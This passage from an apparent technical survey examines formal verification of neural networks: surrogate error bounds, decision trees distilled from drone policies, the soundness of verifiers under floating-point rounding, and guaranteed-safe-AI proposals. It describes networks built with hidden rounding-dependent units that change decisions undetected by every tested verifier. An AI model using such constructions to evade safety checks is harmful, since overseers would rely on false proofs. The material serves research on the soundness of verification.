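ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), if L is not 1.

For ε = 0.01, this gives:

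| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, the distance never exceeds 0.1, however long the process runs. With L = 1.1, keeping it below 0.1 for 50 steps would require a tolerance of about 0.000086. As with layers, errors that always point the same way can reach the bound. All of these bounds require both paths to stay inside the declared domain.

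The formula assumes the steepest slope at every step, which is pessimistic if the system spreads states apart in some regions and draws them together in others. Treating the discrepancy as a disturbance, as Abate and colleagues do, can avoid this assumption. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that the tolerance can vary between boxes and between outputs, so the disturbance can be smaller where the match is tighter.

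### Verified trees and the networks behind them

High average agreement doesn't support arguments like these. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained teams of simulated drones to capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid within 200 steps. Each drone has a neural network that picks one of five moves based on the drone's own observations and messages from nearby drones. Farooq and Iqbal grew a decision tree for each drone from 100,000 recorded decisions. In the five-drone team, the trees picked the same move as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases when given 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, and in 78.2% when given only the raw observations.

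They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in random processes. The model satisfied 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. Its probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. One of the two unmet requirements was a 50% probability of capturing all three targets; the model's probability was 43.8%.

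These results describe the model. For the networks, Farooq and Iqbal prove that the probability of a bad event is at most the tree's probability plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate. Here that is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. A drone's network would depart from its tree about 4.2 times in a full-length episode. For the bound to fall below the 1% limit, the tree could disagree with the network on at most one decision in about 29,000. We also can't treat a different move as a small disturbance, since one wrong step can put two drones in the same cell.

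The evidence about the original networks comes from simulation, where their collision rate was 0.2% over 10,000 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which supports the 1% claim without relying on the trees. The published comparison covers three of the five safety requirements, and the trees and networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on those. They differ by 4.4 points on capturing all the targets. The safety figures may match better because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells.

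Even for the trees, 0.3% is an estimate rather than a sound bound. The model includes occasional random moves, and it predicts the behaviour of neighbouring drones from 1,000 simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal say they don't claim conservative bounds. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in the neighbour estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points. They conclude that the total would still be well below 1%, which is an arithmetic mistake because 1.68 is already more than 1. All the results assume that the drones start at random positions.

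The trees can still help someone inspect the drones' behaviour, although each one has about 1,800 decision points. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 decision points that lead to collision-prone situations.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most proofs about networks ignore rounding. Rounding makes a computer's result depend on the order of operations. In the common 64-bit format, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

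*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), an early demonstration of the problem, found inputs that exposed false proofs from two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that interval arithmetic, zonotopes and CROWN's linear bounds can all exclude outputs that the running network produces if the order of additions is unknown or varies.

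They also built networks that exploit this. One contains a unit that adds up 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, which makes the network change its decisions. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered this unit, but some triggered a version designed to be easier to trigger. On one graphics processor, the network with the easier version classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time. Every verifier they tested missed both the harder unit and another that detects a change in precision.

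Szász and colleagues designed these networks to go wrong, and rounding normally has a much smaller effect. If the running network always stays within ρ of the real-number network, the conclusions above hold with ε + ρ in place of ε. For a single sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard bound on ρ is about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values sum to 100, this is about 0.006. For the planted unit it is about 1,026, a clear sign that the unit's output is unreliable. But these errors can grow in later layers, and the bound doesn't cover hardware that replaces the sum with a different calculation.

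Szász and colleagues don't offer a practical verifier that solves the problem, and they expect such a verifier to need strong assumptions about the computer. If the computer always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, a verifier that follows them exactly gives sound bounds.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight verifiers for C programs on 912 claims about neural-network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One claim is that the function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases. This is true for real numbers but false in 32-bit arithmetic, where raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

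Given 15 minutes per claim, the verifiers reached a correct verdict on 11% of claims on average and a wrong one on 3%. CBMC had the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 violations that don't exist. ESBMC had 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Its 2025 version had 231 correct and ten wrong, and its 2026 version had 114 correct and none wrong.

The tools' average success rate was 42% for single layers and below 10% for every category of complete networks. Proofs about a readable formula can still be hard, even though the formula is much shorter than a network. On claims about individual mathematical functions, the tools averaged 16% correct verdicts and 14% wrong ones.

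### Running the program instead of the network

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing the network with the extracted program. Developers would still train networks to discover useful algorithms. AI tools would then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. Hardware would run only code that came with such a proof.

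They argue that networks are better than ordinary programs at learning, but not at running what they have learned. Training can improve a network through many small changes to its weights, whereas searching through all possible programs is far harder. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software should be able to run it just as efficiently. Proofs are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. A proof checker for the formal system Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python.

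If the program replaces the network, the safety proof no longer depends on how well the two match. The match only affects how much of the network's performance the program keeps, which an average often measures well enough. If the drones followed their decision trees, for example, a disagreement with the original networks wouldn't undermine the PRISM results, though the chance of capturing all three targets might fall from 48.2% to 43.8%. The assumptions about neighbouring drones would still need checking.

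The main technical obstacle is extraction. Researchers have translated small transformers into short programs, and Somani's proof at the scale of GPT-2 is about a model he altered for the purpose. Barez and colleagues write that methods for understanding networks have lagged behind what the networks can do, and that it isn't clear whether current methods are sufficient for the most important failures. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need human-level general intelligence before it could turn its own knowledge into code, so they also suggest having a second AI examine the first one's weights. But if a network relies on a huge number of special cases, the extracted code could be as long as the network and no easier to verify.

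### Where the specification comes from

A surrogate that matches the network exactly also reproduces its harmful outputs, and the match doesn't show which outputs are harmful. We still have to specify what to prove, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, acknowledges that this is difficult. For instance, to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, we need a definition of harm and a model of what happens when people follow the advice. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a system optimises for it.

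The paper replies that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. Some useful requirements are already easy to state, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, we can define a collision between cars without defining correct recognition of every object on the road.

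The first reply shows that the difficulty is common but doesn't reduce it. AI assistance could help more, though people would still have to judge whether the final specification captures what they want. A readable surrogate can also help by revealing rules that nobody thought to forbid. The trees that Ozaki and colleagues extracted from language models predicted "she" for nurses, and a reader can object to that rule without first writing a specification.

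A requirement about harm also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic AI system would keep to its original goal, even if the goal were formalised. He adds that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

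*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that even with an accurate world model, errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

The guarantee can also include the world model's uncertainty. In an example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If this bound holds at each step given no earlier errors, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only about 37%.
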